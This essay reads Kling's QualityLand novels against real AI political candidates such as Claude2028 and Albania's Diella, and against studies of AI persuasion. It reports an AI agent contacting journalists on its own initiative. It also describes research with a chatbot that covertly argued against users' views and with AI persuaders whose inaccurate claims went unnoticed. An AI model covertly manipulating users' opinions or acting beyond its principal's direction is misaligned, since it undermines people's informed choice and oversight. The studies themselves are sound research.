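Kling's other machines hardly support the slogan. Peter's secret collection includes a drone that is afraid of flying, a combat robot with post-traumatic stress disorder and an electronic poet with writer's block. Rassidakis finds the novel's real utopian moment in the life that Peter and Kiki share with them. In the sequel, Peter becomes a therapist for machines, whose moral dilemmas all come from living with imperfect humans. Protecting machines from people begins to look more urgent than protecting people from machines. Rassidakis also points out that this happy household depends on the system, because its members are literally the system's waste.

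Thomas Ramge, another guest on bpb's podcast, would like a utopian version of Kling's technology, with machines that empower people instead of pestering, manipulating or oppressing them. Peter's household comes closer to this than John's presidency would have, because its machines don't govern anyone and everyone knows they constantly make mistakes.

### What Kling has said

Kling has said a good deal about the world of the novel but very little about who should govern it. In *Questions & Answers*, which doesn't mention John, he describes a country where the answer to every question is "OK" and asks why, if the system is so perfect, Peter keeps meeting machines with psychological problems. He also asks why the machines are becoming more human and the people more like machines.

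Kling told a more revealing story at the Taipei book fair in 2019 (Küveler, 2019, *"German Stories" at the 2019 Taipei International Book Exhibition*). He had climbed Elephant Mountain, known for its view of the city, on a cloudy day, and thought that someone should develop an app called ClearSky to remove the clouds from the view on a phone's screen at the push of a button. Then he realised that the developer would charge for the app and make the view available remotely, and everyone would stay at home on the sofa instead of climbing the mountain. The software in this story works perfectly, but the developer's wish to make money and everybody else's laziness spoil the result. TheShop came to run people's lives in more or less the same way.

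Kling's more recent remarks are also about owners. According to osna.fm's *Author Marc-Uwe Kling Speaks Out*, he told the news network Redaktionsnetzwerk Deutschland that technology billionaires threaten democracy through their control of the mass media, and he gave Elon Musk's platform X as an example. He might therefore distrust a machine president mainly because of the people behind it, but he doesn't say so.

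Kling seems not to have taken a side on whether a machine should make political decisions. The closest he comes is joking, in the author biography on the cover of *QualityLand 2.0*, that "Marc-Uwe Kling" is the code name of an artificial intelligence created by the Americans.

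## Machine candidates and AI persuasion in real elections

In 2018, the year after *QualityLand* came out, Michihito Matsuda stood for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, and promised to let artificial intelligence guide his policies. In 2024 Steve Endacott ran for the British parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve", and Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, with a chatbot called VIC. All three lost. Each man was the legal candidate, so voters could only have elected a human who had promised to be guided by AI.

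### Whose name is on the ballot

The closest real counterpart to John of Us, who runs under his own name, is probably Claude2028, a US presidential bid by an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. According to The New World's *The AI candidate running for the White House*, the campaign began when Jenny Nicholson, a former advertising creative, made a flippant remark to Claude about a "Claude for President" sticker. Within an hour, the agent had drafted campaign principles and built a website without her help. It has since answered its own email, posted to the site and written to journalists it found on its own. About forty people joined its discussion group, and one person lost $7,000 on a cryptocurrency created in its honour.

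This candidacy is a thought experiment or a piece of performance art, since the American constitution doesn't let software hold the presidency. Like John, the agent has a woman, Nicholson, as its campaign manager. She also gave it its instructions, and its platform repeats her own broadly liberal principles, so it is fairly clear that she set its goals, even though the agent generates the wording. The agent is more sensible than John about its own limits. His slogan is that machines don't make mistakes, while one of the agent's ten planks is to say "I don't know" when you don't know, and its website lists reasons why an AI president might be a terrible idea.

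Albania went further and appeared to put an AI system in the government. Diella, whose name means "sun", started as an assistant on the state's online services portal. The national information society agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta en*). In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as the minister for public procurement, which involves awarding state contracts and is notoriously corrupt. He argued that nobody could bribe or frighten it and that it would have no favourites, so tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*).

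John's admirers make much the same argument for him. Diella sounded like him at a conference in Berlin that October, where the avatar promised to replace intuition with evidence in government decisions. Rama then joked that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father", according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). John, by contrast, is not loyal to his wealthy backers.

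Diella's problems have come mainly from the people around it. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up* reports that anti-corruption prosecutors had the agency's director and deputy director placed under house arrest on suspicion of using pressure and threats to steer contracts to friendly companies. The investigation was still open on Diella's first anniversary, when ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony. Diella's inability to take bribes is of limited use if the people who build and run it are corrupt. Anila Bisha, the actor who lent the original assistant her face and voice, has also sued the government, saying her contract never covered their use for a minister. The government calls the lawsuit meaningless.

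Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the presidential decrees behind Diella's appointment. The court refused on 8 October 2026, so the decrees remain in force. However, it held that the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The full judgment followed in November. It describes Diella as an AI platform, not an official or a constitutional body, as JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) reports. The decrees also created no new ministry, according to the headline of Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026).

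Diella, presented as the world's first AI minister, is therefore not legally a minister. Rama, who had claimed personal supervision of Diella, continues to promote it. In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, he said his government had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026). It is hard to see how Diella itself could be held accountable. A company that unfairly lost a contract would still have to complain to human officials or a human judge.

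Kling ends the nomination scene before anyone can ask whether an android may lawfully become president. By the Albanian court's reasoning, QualityLand would first need to change its law so that John could bear responsibility for what he did in office. Even then, the usual penalties wouldn't suit him well. A human president can lose a career, a fortune or their freedom, but John has little to lose except his existence, and sending him to the scrap press seems too severe a punishment for a failure such as a bad budget.

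### Whether voters would want one

None of these cases is a good test of whether people prefer machines to politicians. Rama announced Diella after his party won its fourth general election in a row, so Albanians never voted on Diella. Matsuda, Endacott and Miller all lost, but unusual outsiders generally lose anyway.

Experiments on political messages offer indirect evidence, some of which favours John. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a series of experiments in which people were more open to the opposing side when they thought a message came from an AI. In one experiment they were also more willing to share the counterarguments and look for more, and in another they felt less hostile towards the other side. Perhaps people find it easier to concede a point to something that won't gloat. If so, voters who would never listen to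 Tony Party Leader might listen to an android.

Other Americans showed no such preference for the machine. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports on an experiment in which more than 1,500 people read messages about public policies, some labeled as written by an AI and others as written by a human expert. The messages moved opinion by almost ten points, and the labels didn't change how persuasive they were, although most people believed the labels.

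People can find an argument convincing and still object to a machine making it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) report a preregistered experiment in the United States and Britain on how people evaluate campaigns that use AI to contact voters. People judged campaigns less favourably both for trying to persuade and for using AI. A party that nominated an android would presumably face the same objections on a larger scale.

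These experiments are all about messages and campaigning, so they don't show how people would vote if the ballot offered them an android and Conrad Cook. Voters in QualityLand already let software choose their dinner, friends and partners, so we can probably infer little about them from British and American unease about AI in campaigns. That unease would be a better guide to John's chances if he ran in Britain or America today.

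### How well machines argue

Cook complains that John's arguments are "only arguments", and for most of the campaign the polls seem to confirm this. Real AI systems argue much more successfully. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Either an AI or a human tried to change their mind, and nobody told them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

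The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, while ordinary people moved it by 4.7. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place. They moved opinion by 9.7 points after this practice, still about four points less than the AI systems.

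In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were professional canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, while Claude increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims very closely predicted how far opinion moved.

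This is evidence against Cook's theory of politics, but it doesn't fully support John's either. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong also had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. A chatbot that invented facts for Cook might therefore do about as well as one that couldn't lie.

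*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which is close to what John means by the force of the better argument. But somebody who receives 37 claims in fourteen minutes has to inspect more than two a minute. Some people in these experiments may have weighed the reasons carefully, and others may just have been impressed by how many there were.

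John also campaigns on a talk show, where he can't use his main strength as a machine because he has to speak at human speed and let Cook interrupt. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, so their result may not apply to television, but it suggests that John should spend less time in studios and hold long written conversations with all voters at once, even if this unsettled people.

### Getting people to listen

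Changing someone's view of a policy may not win their vote. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* summarises the experiment closest to an election, published in *Nature*, in which more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) likewise found, in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, that current models outperform standard campaign advertisements. Even so, a four-point shift on a preference scale will leave most people voting as they had planned.

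The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation in the last week before an election would therefore matter more than one months earlier.

A bigger difficulty is that participants in these studies agree to have the conversation, and voters usually don't. To avoid this problem, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had 3,160 people use a chatbot over eight weeks, randomly assigned to three groups. The first group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive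 conversation. The stealth chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The most likely explanation is that economic policy seldom comes up when people ask for recipes or help with an email, while an open conversation is entirely about it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument.

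Campaigns in the American midterms of November 2026 ran into the same problem. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, some experimented with AI texting, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, or 1,700 out of every 100,000. Even if each of them were as easy to persuade as the participants in the open conversation, about 360 would change their answer, which could decide only a very close race.

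Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence than the reply rate, because advertisements can't reply to voters as chatbots can, polls go wrong for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertising. The reply rate also fits Kling's story well, since the people who would gain most from John's programme never hear his arguments.

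Those who did listen to John would know that he was trying to persuade them, since he was running for president, and this probably matters more than his being an android. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 British policy questions, chosen because AI had already proved persuasive on them. Telling people they were talking to an AI made little difference, but telling them that it intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 questions.

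QualityLand's digital assistants have neither of John's handicaps. Their users talk to them all day, think of them as helpers and ask them outright whom to vote for. Velez and colleagues' stealthy chatbot had eight weeks and had to wait for its subject to come up, while assistants in QualityLand have had years. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that influence could pass to the companies that supply persuasive AI, since they can decide which positions it argues for.
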